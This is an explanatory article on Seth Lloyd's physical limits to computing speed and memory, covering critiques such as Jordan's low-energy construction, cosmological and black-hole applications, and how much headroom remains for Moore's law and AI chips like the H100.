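# Seth Lloyd's physical limits of computation and what they imply for forecasts of AI growth

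## Seth Lloyd and the two physical laws behind his limits

Seth Lloyd is a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works on quantum computing, which processes information in single atoms, photons and other systems small enough to follow the rules of quantum mechanics. In his 2000 paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd asked how fast a computer could run and how much it could store if the laws of physics were the only obstacle. He concluded that a computer's energy limits its speed and its maximum entropy limits its memory.

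Lloyd has also argued that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, is running out, and that there will be no "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence as machines design ever better machines. How far the physical limits support those forecasts depends on what the limits are based on.

Lloyd argued that the limits can be calculated from only a few constants of nature, such as the speed of light and Planck's constant, without knowing what computers will look like in a hundred years. He added that nothing guarantees engineers will ever reach the limits.

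### Bits, operations and states

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between 0 and 1. An operation, or op, is one elementary logical step on a bit or a few bits. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. AND takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. FANOUT copies a bit. Chains of these three can carry out any calculation on bits, though a single multiplication on a chip takes many of them. A logic gate is the physical device that performs an operation.

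Every bit is stored in a physical object, and quantum mechanics describes the object's condition by its state. You can picture a state as an arrow in an abstract space. Physicists call two states orthogonal if their arrows are at right angles, and a measurement can tell such states apart with certainty. States whose arrows are at a smaller angle overlap, so any measurement will sometimes confuse them. A memory that never misreads a 0 as a 1 must therefore store them as orthogonal states.

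Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system can have. A system with W possible arrangements has entropy S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin.

### Energy limits speed

A system with an exactly definite energy never changes in any way a measurement could detect. Change requires a spread of energies, and in 1945 Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm published a relation between that spread and the minimum time a change takes. If ΔE is the spread (the standard deviation of the energies a measurement might find), the system needs at least πħ/2ΔE seconds to reach an orthogonal state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. Lloyd regards this as the correct reading of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle for energy and time, rather than the popular but mistaken version that measuring an energy precisely takes a long time.

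The Mandelstam–Tamm relation alone would not limit the speed of a system with a fixed average energy. Even if that average is modest, a small chance of a very high energy can make the spread in energy enormous. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin gave a bound on speed that depends only on the average energy E above the system's lowest possible energy.

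Their proof is short. Write the starting state as a superposition, or quantum combination, of states with definite energies E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, measured from the lowest, and let pₙ be the probability of finding energy Eₙ. Each component turns like a clock hand, at a rate proportional to its energy. After time t the overlap between the new state and the old one is

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ).

(This S is an overlap and has nothing to do with entropy.) The new state is orthogonal to the old one when S(t) = 0, so both the real and the imaginary part must vanish. Now cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) for every x ≥ 0. Putting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the energies gives

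Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S.

Set both parts of S to zero, and t ≥ πħ/2E follows. This is the Margolus–Levitin theorem.

Lloyd's simplest example is a NOT on one quantum bit, or qubit, with two energy levels, 0 and 2E. Logical 0 is the two levels in equal parts with a plus sign between them, and logical 1 is the same with a minus sign. The phase of the upper component rotates while that of the lower one stays fixed. After πħ/2E seconds the upper component's phase has made half a turn, which changes the plus to a minus and the 0 to a 1. The average energy is E, so the flip takes exactly the shortest time the theorem allows. If E is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules, roughly the energy of a chemical bond, the flip takes about 10^−15 seconds.

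AND and FANOUT, which Lloyd builds from the Toffoli gate, can run at the same rate. The Toffoli gate has three inputs and flips the third only if the first two are 1. A system that passes through a long series of different states, instead of alternating between two, can change state at only half that rate. Margolus and Levitin therefore calculate that one extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second, while Lloyd's formula gives 6 × 10^33.

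The speed limit for a whole computer is the sum of the limits for its gates. A gate with energy Eᵢ performs at most 2Eᵢ/πħ operations per second, and the energies sum to E, so the computer performs at most 2E/πħ operations per second. This is Lloyd's speed limit, and it doesn't depend on the number of gates. If a designer divides the energy equally among N gates working in parallel, each gate runs at 1/N the speed of a single gate with all the energy, so the total rate is the same. Average energies add, but spreads in energy do not (the spread of N identical, independent gates is only √N times that of one), so the theorem about averages is the one that gives a simple total.

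Small quantum devices already work near the limit if E counts only the energy of the interaction that drives the gate. Lloyd reported this for the atomic and magnetic-resonance machines of 2000. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) inferred these energies from gate times on a cloud-based processor and got the order of magnitude typical of superconducting qubits. Ordinary chips are far from this limit. Michele Reilly and Lloyd point out in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) that most of a chip's energy is in the mass of its particles and does no logic, and that each gate moves millions of electrons.

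### Entropy limits memory

The second limit, on how much information a system can store, comes from counting its distinguishable states. Three switches that can each be up or down have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings and store three bits. A system with W distinguishable states stores log₂ W bits. Since its entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, the number of bits is S/(k ln 2), and the most a system can store is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. That maximum depends on how much energy and volume the system has.

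Entropy usually measures disorder, but Lloyd uses a computer's maximum entropy to measure its memory because it counts the states the computer could be in. The computer in his argument is always in one definite state, so its actual entropy is zero. Reilly and Lloyd later refined the rule for machines that fall short of this ideal. A bit that heat has already randomised can't store information, so the usable memory is the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy.

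### Energy present and energy lost

The speed limit requires energy to be present in a gate while it works, but the gate need not turn any of that energy into heat. In principle, a computer can draw energy from a battery, use it to flip a bit quickly, and put it back.

John von Neumann supposed around 1949 that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this is true only of irreversible operations, whose inputs can't always be recovered from their outputs. NOT is reversible because its output reveals its input. AND is irreversible because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0. Erasing a bit is also irreversible. The microscopic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the information in an erased bit passes into the random motion of the surrounding molecules. Their entropy rises by k ln 2,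 and the computer gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat at temperature T. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per erased bit.

Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid erasure, because reversible operations suffice for any computation. Yves Lecerf had found the logical half of this result ten years earlier, but few people noticed. The Toffoli gate, for example, can compute AND reversibly. When its third input is 0, its third output is the AND of the first two inputs. Those two inputs also come out unchanged, so the gate erases no information.

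In practice, some heat is unavoidable. Noise flips bits, and a computer that corrects these errors has to erase the record of them, which releases at least as much heat as Landauer's principle requires. Reilly and Lloyd note that this heat grows with the length of the computation, however small the error rate.

The two laws require very different amounts of energy at familiar speeds. Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a gate needs about 1.7 × 10^−25 joules to flip a bit in a billionth of a second, some 17,000 times less than the Landauer limit at room temperature. As the energy used per step falls, a machine that erases a bit at every step therefore reaches Landauer's limit long before Lloyd's. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor loses about 10^−16 joules per operation, well above both limits.

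### Does every operation have to end in a distinguishable state?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how soon a system can reach an orthogonal state. To make it a limit on computers, Lloyd must also assume that each operation takes the machine to such a state. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, justify this assumption by arguing that only orthogonal states can be told apart without error, so a move between them "can be taken as the elementary step". The assumption is reasonable, but it is still a convention.

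The premise is true for a classical computer, whose memory holds definite 0s and 1s at each step. Cottrell and Montero (2017) explain this in *Complexity Is Simple!* and show that the premise need not hold exactly. An operation that leaves an overlap of 0.1 with the old state still needs at least 88% of the Margolus–Levitin time. But once the overlap passes about 0.84, the bound no longer sets a minimum time, and quantum computers can use gates that change the state this little.

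Stephen Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, turned this loophole into a full counterexample. He started from a design by Richard Feynman in which a second set of qubits acts as a clock, and each tick applies the next gate of the program. Jordan puts the clock into a wave packet, a superposition spread over roughly as many ticks as the program has gates, so it doesn't show one definite time. Idle ticks before and after the program ensure that no gate has acted at the start and that, with high probability (at least 88% in his worked example), all of them have acted at the end.

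As the packet travels along the clock, the machine passes through only about three orthogonal states, whether the program has a thousand gates or a billion. Broad packets also carry little energy. For a program of G gates, the average energy falls as 1/G², while the rate of computing falls only as 1/G. Operations per second per joule therefore grow in proportion to G without limit, whereas Lloyd's formula sets a fixed maximum. (Jordan gives the Margolus–Levitin time as twice its correct value, but this doesn't affect the argument that the growth is unlimited.) The gates still run in order because their timings are all uncertain together.

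Jordan's machine uses little energy, but its basic form slows down as programs get longer. Making it fast at a fixed energy requires strengthening the interactions between its qubits by a factor of about G² for a program of G gates. Jordan leaves open whether unlimited speed is possible if the strength of those interactions is also bounded. It is also unknown whether such a machine could withstand noise. The simplest version needs about one extra clock qubit per gate.

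Jordan thinks it unlikely that the universe permits unlimited computing speed, but he argues that energy alone does not rule it out. He says a limit needs further assumptions, for instance about how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel between them. Light crosses 10^−10 metres, about the size of an atom, in 3 × 10^−19 seconds. A limit based on signal speed at that spacing would allow steps about 3,000 times shorter than the 10^−15 seconds for a flip at chemical energies.

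*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) comes closest to a reply. It says Jordan's comparison might be unfair, because a physical process that mimics a circuit is not yet a complete algorithm, and the circuit unsurprisingly takes more resources than the process it describes. Sinitsyn nevertheless agreed that the loophole is real and offered a cleaner example. A machine reads a long string of 0s and 1s and must name a number, either 0 or n, that is *not* the remainder when the count of 1s is divided by 2n. A single qubit can do this by rotating through an angle of π/n at each 1. Its states before and after each rotation overlap heavily, but the two states that must be told apart at the end are orthogonal. Each rotation needs only 1/n of the energy of a full flip in the same time. The problem is contrived, and the rotations must become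 more precise as the string gets longer, but the task is digital and its answer can be checked.

So the theorem supports a narrower claim than the one Lloyd drew from it. A machine that moves to a distinguishable state at every step, as digital chips do, cannot take more than 2E/πħ steps per second. A quantum machine working on the same problem in small, overlapping steps could in principle exceed that rate, and nobody has established what limit would apply instead. The theorem also doesn't limit what a program achieves with each operation, so a better algorithm can solve the same problem in fewer operations. Reilly and Lloyd restated the bound in 2025 for operations "capable of flipping a bit", which is the defensible version, but they did not discuss Jordan's construction.

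Later work fits this reading. Nasr (2026), in *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables*, asks how much average energy it takes to shift the expected result of a measurement, and finds that the minimum product of energy and time grows with the square of the shift. Halving the shift therefore cuts the minimum to a quarter. The opposite question is whether a useful computer can reach the limit at all. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) stresses that a computer needs far more structure than a system that merely passes through orthogonal states, and derives a rate that a universal computer can achieve.

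In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) use the kind of extra physics that Jordan called for, though for a different purpose. They consider schemes that speed up a computer relative to its user through effects such as the slowing of time near a heavy mass. If the equipment can withstand energies up to E, the speed-up can grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) at most about E/ħ times per second. This blocks one route to unlimited computing, but it doesn't cap the number of small quantum steps a machine can take per joule.

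## The limits for one kilogram of matter and for the whole universe

To put numbers on the two laws, Lloyd imagined an "ultimate laptop", a computer that has the mass and volume of an ordinary laptop (one kilogram and one litre) and runs at both limits.

### The ultimate laptop

The laptop's speed depends on how much energy a kilogram contains. Einstein's E = mc² gives 8.99 × 10^16 joules. Lloyd (2001), in *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, compared this to about a week's output from all the world's nuclear power plants. The speed limit is then

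2E/πħ = 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second.

The memory is harder to calculate, because it depends on how many different states that much energy can take inside a litre. An exact count would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, so Lloyd borrowed a method that cosmologists use for the early universe. Entropy is highest when all the matter has turned into radiation. For a box of volume V filled with light at temperature T, the energy is

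E = π²V(kT)⁴/15ħ³c³.

When the energy of one kilogram of matter fills one litre as radiation, the temperature T is 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. The radiation's entropy is 4E/3T, or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 converts this to 2.13 × 10^31 bits.

This figure is slightly low because it counts only photons and omits other light particles. The error hardly matters, since even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would multiply the memory by just ten. Entropy also grows as the fourth root of the volume, so a computer of 10,000 litres with the same energy would have only ten times the memory.

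Dividing the speed by the memory gives about 2.5 × 10^19 flips per second for each bit. Light takes about 3 × 10^−10 seconds to cross the ten-centimetre laptop, and in that time each bit can flip nearly 10^10 times. The machine is therefore highly parallel, and its parts must do most of their work without exchanging signals. It would suit a problem that splits into many independent pieces, but would spend most of its time waiting if every step needed a result from the far side of the laptop.

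### The same kilogram as a black hole

A smaller computer spends less time on communication between its parts. Lloyd therefore considered compressing the one-kilogram computer until it becomes a black hole. Its radius would then be 2Gm/c² (G is the gravitational constant), or 1.485 × 10^−27 metres, which is over 500 billion times smaller than a proton's.

A one-kilogram black hole has the same energy as any other kilogram of matter, so its speed limit is still 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second. Its memory is much smaller, because a black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, which for one kilogram gives 3.827 × 10^16 bits, or about 4.8 petabytes. Since the energy is divided among so few bits, each one flips in 7 × 10^−35 seconds. A signal needs only about 1.6 × 10^−35 seconds to travel round the surface to the other side, so every bit can communicate with every other during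 a single operation, and the computation is fully serial.

Lloyd suggested that someone could program a black hole computer by arranging the matter that collapses to form it, and read the answer in the radiation the black hole emits as it evaporates. This works only if the radiation carries information about what fell in. In 2001, when Lloyd described the idea, Stephen Hawking had a bet with the physicist John Preskill that the radiation carries no such information. A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. Lloyd left open whether a black hole could compute even in principle, because the answer depends on a quantum theory of gravity that physicists don't yet have.

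### What stands in the way

Lloyd never suggested that the ultimate laptop was a practical design. A thermonuclear explosion releases some of the energy in mass, but nobody can control matter in that state well enough to compute with it. Quantum computers run at low energies and temperatures because their designers need that control.

Lloyd illustrated computing under extreme conditions with a real experiment, the collision of two heavy nuclei in the accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The resulting fireball lasts about 10^−25 seconds. He estimated that it can perform about 10^4 operations on 10^4 bits in that time, which is a very simple computation. Physicists can program it only by choosing the initial state of the nuclei.

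Errors are a further problem, and Lloyd calculated how serious it is. A computer that corrects its mistakes has to send the record of them out through its surface. If the laptop does this by glowing at 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin, it can get rid of about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. It performs over 10^50 operations per second, so at most about one in 10^10 can go wrong. Even at that error rate, the laptop would have to take in useful energy and give off heat at about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd concluded that the laptop would have to run more slowly than the speed limit allows.

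The speed limit requires the laptop's energy to be present, but doesn't require the laptop to use it up. Without a fresh supply of energy, however, the laptop would radiate away its whole kilogram in about 0.2 nanoseconds, after some 10^41 operations. The effect would be much the same as in Science News' *Going to digital extremes*, which described the machine as turning all its mass into energy in its "first and only run".

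### A computer that keeps its atoms

Lloyd also gave a limit for ordinary matter, which is more useful for forecasts about real machines. For a computer that stores one bit in each atomic nucleus and computes with the electric and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons, he put the top speed at about 10^15 operations per bit per second. He didn't show the calculation, but the rate matches the 10^−15 seconds that a bit flip takes at about one electron-volt, the energy of a chemical bond.

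A kilogram contains about 10^25 nuclei, so the total is 10^40 operations per second. A computer at this limit for ordinary matter would need ten seconds to match the 10^41 operations the laptop performs in the brief time it exists.

| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Bits | Flips per bit per second | Flips while a signal crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot radiation in one litre | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^19 | about 10^10 |
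| A black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^34 | about 0.2 |
| Ordinary matter | 10^40 | 10^25 | 10^15 | about 3 × 10^5 |

Keeping the atoms intact lowers the maximum speed by a factor of about 50 billion but the maximum memory by a factor of only about two million. Lloyd therefore expected engineers to get closer to the memory limit than to the speed limit. When he wrote, quantum computers already stored one bit per atom.

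At 10^12 bits per second, a computer with 10^23 bits of memory would take over 3,000 years to read them one after another (Lloyd rounded this up to 10,000), so it would need many channels working at once.

Heat is a greater difficulty. If the machine erased one bit per operation at room temperature, the Landauer limit would make it give off at least 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a million times the power that humanity uses. To limit the heat to one kilowatt, it could erase no more than one bit in every 3 × 10^16 operations. So 10^40 operations per second is a ceiling for an almost perfectly reversible computer. A kilogram of conventional chips, which erase bits constantly, would melt long before reaching it.

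### The universe since the Big Bang

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd asked how many operations all the matter in the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. He wanted only the right power of ten, so he dropped factors such as 2 and π.

If the universe has age t, light has had time to reach us from a distance of about ct. (The expansion of space makes the true distance somewhat larger, which Lloyd ignored.) The volume within that distance is about c³t³. If the average density of matter is ρ, the energy in the volume is ρc² × c³t³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

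operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

With a density of 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10^10 years, the answer is about 10^120.

Lloyd then found a simpler formula. The universe is close to its critical density, at which galaxies have just enough energy of motion to escape one another's gravity. A galaxy of mass m at distance R recedes at a speed of about R/t, so its energy of motion is about mR²/2t². Its gravitational energy is 4πGmρR²/3. Setting the two equal, and again dropping the numerical factors, gives ρ ≈ 1/Gt². The total becomes

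operations ≈ t²c⁵/Għ = (t/t_P)²,

where t_P is the Planck time, 5.39 × 10^−44 seconds, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects are equally important. The total grows as the square of the age because older universes have had more time to compute and also have more matter in view.

For an age of 13.8 billion years, this second formula gives nearly 10^122 because of the combined effect of the factors Lloyd dropped. Lloyd (2002), in *The Computational Universe*, was untroubled by the difference, remarking that a factor of a hundred is acceptable in astrophysics.

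The early universe adds little to the total. When radiation dominated, the possible rate of computing was proportional to 1/√t, where t is the time since the beginning. This rate has no upper limit as t approaches zero, but it rises slowly enough that the total number of operations stays finite. Over any part of that period, the total is at most twice what could have been done in the same time at the rate allowed by the energy left at the end. Inflation, the burst of rapid expansion that many cosmologists place at the very beginning, allows at most 10^32 operations even on Lloyd's most generous estimate.

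To estimate the universe's memory, Lloyd imagined turning all its matter into radiation, as he did for the laptop. The number of bits is then the number of operations raised to the power 3/4, or 10^90. He got a larger figure by including gravity. According to the holographic principle, a conjecture based on the physics of black holes, the most information a region can hold is proportional to its surface area. For the visible universe this gives (t/t_P)² again, or 10^120 bits. Lloyd called this figure provisional, because it applies quantum rules to gravity without a quantum theory of gravity.

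Human computing was tiny by comparison. Lloyd estimated that all computers had performed 10^31 operations in the previous two years. This was a deliberate overestimate, which assumed a billion computers, each running at a billion clock cycles per second and performing 100,000 operations per cycle.

### What the figures mean

Lloyd gave three readings of these numbers. The simplest is that a computer made from all the matter in the universe could have done at most 10^120 operations by now. Only this reading matters for how far computers can grow. Jordan's objection to the speed limit applies to it too.

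The numbers are also lower bounds on the bits and operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's history step by step. Lloyd called this uncontroversial too, which is reasonable for a simulation that detailed. But a simulation that only has to predict a particular outcome can leave out most of the detail, just as astronomers predict eclipses without tracking the atoms in the Moon.

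The controversial reading treats the universe as a computer and 10^120 as the number of operations it has performed. The Margolus–Levitin theorem gives only a maximum, so to get a count, Lloyd had to define an operation as any change that rotates part of the universe's quantum state by an average of 90 degrees. He argued that this definition is sensible for a quantum computer, but admitted that its use for the whole universe was an open question. Most of these operations would be particles moving and colliding, and the universe would, in Lloyd's words, be "computing" its own evolution.

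Lloyd said the paper brought him "hate mail" from famous scientists and that the journal received angry letters. The argument had begun a year earlier on Edge, a website where scientists publish talks and essays. Eight people responded to his 2001 piece there in the site's Reality Club, including the physicist Lee Smolin and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Both returned to the subject in talks that December, which Edge (2001) summarised. Smolin said he had no idea what physicists meant when they said that everything is computation, though he could see why it would be nice if the idea proved useful. Lanier complained that people overused the computer as a metaphor, which he blamed on naive philosophy.

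The dispute was partly about what "computation" means. According to Edge's *Rebooting Civilization II* (2002), physicists, computer scientists and a psychologist met in July 2001 and failed to agree on a definition. In his 2002 talk, Lloyd replied that if computation just means processing information, then the universe obviously computes. A spinning coin changes from heads to tails, and every atom in it also changes state. He accepted that many people expect more of a computer, such as the ability to run any program, and said he had not proved that the universe has this ability at its smallest scales.

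Four years later, Lloyd called it "a scientific fact that the universe is a big computer" in *Quantum Monkeys* (2006). One of his arguments was that he owned a computer, so the laws of physics must allow computation. That shows that some arrangements of matter can run any program, but not that a cloud of gas is running one.

Lloyd also argued, in a short piece for Edge, that a quantum computer could simulate the universe accurately with a finite amount of computation, so there is no obvious way to tell the universe from a very large quantum circuit. He makes the same claim in his book *Programming the Universe*, and Technology Review's *Q&A* (2006) challenged him on it. The quantum-computing researcher Dave Bacon answered the general idea in *I am the anti-Wolfram* (2006). Any simulation has a fixed accuracy, and a more accurate one needs a bigger computer. Bacon argued that unless experiments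 find a smallest unit at which the detail stops, believing that the universe is a quantum computer is no different from not believing it. His objection is strong, because when two ideas predict the same observations, there is no reason to prefer the stranger one.

Lloyd thought that treating the universe as a computer could explain why it is complex. Monkeys typing at random on typewriters produce nonsense, but if a computer runs what they type as programs, some short programs will produce elaborate patterns. Lloyd suggested that random quantum events program the universe in the same way. In *The Universe as Quantum Computer*, Lloyd (2013) still held that this accounts for the mixture of order and randomness around us. In 2002, he had proposed to support the idea by showing that the known laws of particle physics are capable of universal computation. Such a proof would show that the explanation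 is possible, but not that the universe's complexity arose this way.

Some physicists accepted Lloyd's figures and applied them to other questions. Beenakker (2007), in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, proposed that whatever could not be computed within the age of the universe belongs to metaphysics rather than physics. He based this on Lloyd's claim that the universe is a computer, but his proposal requires only the upper bound on how much the universe could have computed.

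### The "Lloyd bound" for black holes

Physicists who study black holes have also used Lloyd's speed limit. In certain models, a black hole is mathematically equivalent to a quantum system without gravity, a relationship called holography. The black hole's interior grows for a very long time, and one conjecture is that this growth corresponds to an increase in the quantum system's complexity, which is roughly the smallest number of simple gates that could produce its state.

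If complexity is a count of gates, a limit on gates per second should also limit how fast complexity grows. *Thoughts on Holographic Complexity and its Basis-dependence* (2018) describes how physicists replaced the energy in Lloyd's argument with a black hole's mass M. In units where ħ and c equal 1, the conjectured maximum growth rate is 2M/π, which they called the Lloyd bound. They expected uncharged black holes to reach it at late times, because black holes are thought to scramble information faster than anything else.

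Whether the bound holds depends partly on how physicists measure complexity inside the black hole. One proposal uses the volume of the interior, and another uses its action, a quantity from which physicists derive the equations of motion. *On the Time Dependence of Holographic Complexity* (2017) found that the growth rate measured by the action always rises above its late-time value, and that smaller black holes break the bound by more. It suggested that the measure may not be reliable over very short times. According to *General Bounds on Holographic Complexity* (2021), earlier work had already shown that the bound cannot hold for the action, which can change at an unlimited rate even when the mass is finite. The 2021 paper proved part of a related bound for the volume, in which the maximum rate is not simply proportional to the energy.

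Whether the bound holds also depends on the type of black hole. *Holographic Complexity Bounds* (2019) confirmed that the simplest kind reaches the bound exactly. It also linked violations in some theories with an extra field to a negative value of a quantity resembling volume. *Complexity as a holographic probe of strong cosmic censorship* (2021) describes an earlier version of the bound that worked for small charged black holes but failed for larger ones.

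In models where space ends on a surface with its own gravity, *Holographic complexity* (2023) found violations of the limit partway through the black hole's evolution. It traced them to a breach of the weak energy condition, which rules out negative energy densities. But in a related model with two rigid surfaces, *Wedge Holographic Complexity in Karch-Randall Braneworld* (2024) found that complexity growth approaches the limit from below.

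These violations count against a conjecture named after Lloyd, but they don't affect his limit on digital computers. *Complexity as a holographic probe of strong cosmic censorship* uses his name for the conjecture only for historical reasons. Cottrell and Montero had already shown that Lloyd's limit need not hold for gates that change a quantum state only slightly, and complexity counts those gates too.

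## What the limits imply for the growth of computing power

Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter means that the growth of computing power must end at some point, but it doesn't give the date or restrict how fast computers can improve before then.

In his 2019 essay *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, Lloyd wrote that no exponential increase lasts forever. His example was an atomic explosion, which grows exponentially only until it runs out of fuel. The comparison is sound, but it also shows that growth can be very large and fast before it ends. If each uranium atom that splits causes two more to split, about 80 doublings will split a whole kilogram in around a millionth of a second. Real bombs usually blow themselves apart before most of the fuel has split. A forecast for computers likewise depends on how many doublings are left, how long each one takes,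 and whether something else stops the growth before physical limits do.

### How many doublings are left

The number of doublings between a present computer and a limit is its headroom. Each factor of ten is 3.32 doublings.

In 2000, Lloyd compared the ultimate laptop with a computer of the day, which he said performed 10^10 operations per second and had 10^10 bits of memory. He put the gap at forty orders of magnitude and calculated that Moore's law would close it in 250 years, though he thought it "highly unlikely" that the trend would last that long. Forty orders of magnitude is about 133 doublings, which would take 266 years at two years per doubling or 199 years at 18 months. Lloyd's 250 years implies a doubling time of about 22.6 months, which roughly matches the two-year version of Moore's law he quoted.

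The gap in memory is much smaller, at 21 orders of magnitude, or 70 doublings. If memory and speed both doubled every two years, memory would reach its limit after 140 years, more than a century before speed did.

These dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point. In his 2002 paper on the universe, Lloyd used a deliberately high estimate of 10^14 operations per second for an ordinary computer, 10,000 times his figure from two years earlier. Starting from the higher figure removes only 13 doublings, which brings the dates forward by 27 years, while shortening the doubling time from 24 months to 18 brings them forward by 67 years.

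The same calculation can be applied to the whole universe. Lloyd estimated 10^31 operations for all computers in the two years to 2001 and 10^120 for the universe. The difference is 89 orders of magnitude, or 296 doublings, which would take 591 years at two years per doubling or 443 years at 18 months. Lloyd told an audience in 2002 that Moore's law "has to end in about 600 years, without doubt", which again fits a two-year doubling.

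If computing power doubled every two years, it would exhaust all the matter within reach well before Lloyd's deadline. The figure of 10^120 requires matter from billions of light-years away, but a civilisation that spread out at the speed of light for 600 years would have reached only 600 light-years.

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman also arrived at 600 years, but from a different argument. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. They imagined machines that travel outward at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it back. Only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon is close enough for the energy to return, and the expansion weakens the beams by another factor of eight on average. That leaves about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

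They then divided this energy by the minimum heat released by processing a bit at the lowest temperature an accelerating universe allows, about 3 × 10^−30 kelvin. This gave 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. Space is now at 2.7 kelvin, where the same energy would be enough to process only about 10^90 bits, so their ceiling assumes a civilisation willing to wait an extremely long time for the universe to cool.

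### A current AI chip

A modern comparison is the H100, a chip that Nvidia designed for AI and that researchers often use as a reference point. It has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, uses 700 watts and performs 989 trillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*).

Lloyd's limits are expressed in elementary operations, and a single 16-bit calculation takes thousands of them. In a typical chip, about a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle. For the H100, that is 1.5 × 10^19 switches per second, or about 15,000 per calculation. If each switch counts as one operation, and the chip with its packaging and cooling weighs a kilogram, the ordinary-matter limit of 10^40 operations per second is 7 × 10^20 times the H100's rate. Reaching it would take 69 doublings,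 or 138 years at two years each.

Counting each calculation as a single operation would wrongly add 14 doublings to the number remaining before the limit. The choice of chip matters much less, since a chip ten times faster would have only 3.3 fewer doublings remaining.

Lloyd's limits allow more than a century of growth at the pace of Moore's law, so if Moore's law is ending now, something other than those limits must be the cause.

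### What Lloyd has said about Moore's law

In a 2001 talk, Lloyd said that Moore's law must eventually stop at his limits, where every available physical resource is used to compute. But he didn't expect it to get that far. In 2000 he had called it "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and said that it would break down at some point. He also said that two more decades of progress at the same rate would produce computers that work at the scale of single atoms. Computers did not reach that scale in that time. On Ho and colleagues' figures, the H100 has one transistor per 10,000 square nanometres, so neighbouring transistors are about 100 nanometres apart, or hundreds of atoms.

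In the 2001 talk, Lloyd was relaxed about predictions that Moore's law would end. He said people had predicted this in the early 1970s because they thought manufacturers couldn't make parts smaller than ten microns. They were now predicting it again because the insulation between wires was only a few atoms thick, so electrons could leak through it by quantum tunnelling. Lloyd said this might stop the law, "but so far nothing has stopped it".

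Lloyd (2019) was more pessimistic in *Communal Intelligence*. He said that processor speeds had stopped rising at about three gigahertz around 2003 because faster chips would have melted. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip. He added that when transistors are smaller than about five nanometres, they leak more current, random variation in the number of electrons adds noise, and the wiring gets harder. He concluded that Moore's law was "fragmenting" into different kinds of machine rather than ending. These included graphics processors (GPUs), chips that users can rewire, and "neuromorphic" chips modelled on the brain.

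Lloyd was right about heat. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that Intel cancelled a four-gigahertz processor in 2004 because its power density would have required awkward cooling. For decades, engineers could shrink transistors without making the chip hotter, because each transistor's power use fell with its size. When power use stopped falling this way, they had to leave parts of a chip switched off or run them slowly.

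The evidence on leakage is less favourable to him. In the early 2000s, industry forecasters expected leakage to become the main drain on a chip's power by the end of that decade. Ho and colleagues report that manufacturers instead adopted fin-shaped transistors, which leak thousands of times less, and that leakage accounted for under 2% of a processor's energy in a 2014 measurement. They expect it to stay negligible even in the most efficient conventional chips, as long as the voltage is not too low. Most of the energy now goes into charging and discharging wires.

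### What has kept growing

Moore's law originally described growth in the number of components on a chip. People also use the name for growth in a chip's speed, the computation it does per joule and the total amount of computing available, and these no longer grow at the same rate.

Transistor density has slowed the most. According to Ho and colleagues, the industry's 2022 roadmap expected the spacing between transistor gates to shrink only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. Doubling the density every two years over that period would require shrinking both dimensions more than 13-fold, or stacking transistors in layers. ("3 nanometre" is the name of the manufacturing process that has the 48-nanometre spacing, and not the size of anything on the chip.)

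Chips have kept getting faster even though their clocks have not. The H100's clock is slower than that of a good desktop processor from 2003, but the chip performs about 10^15 calculations per second because it does so many at once. Specialisation also helps. In slides for a 2026 talk at Stanford, the computer scientist John Hennessy showed that control circuits take up 30% of an Intel processor core but only 2% of an AI chip that Google introduced in 2017, a reduction that designers can make only once. Hennessy listed packaging, the connections between components, and energy as the drivers of chip design from 2025 onwards.

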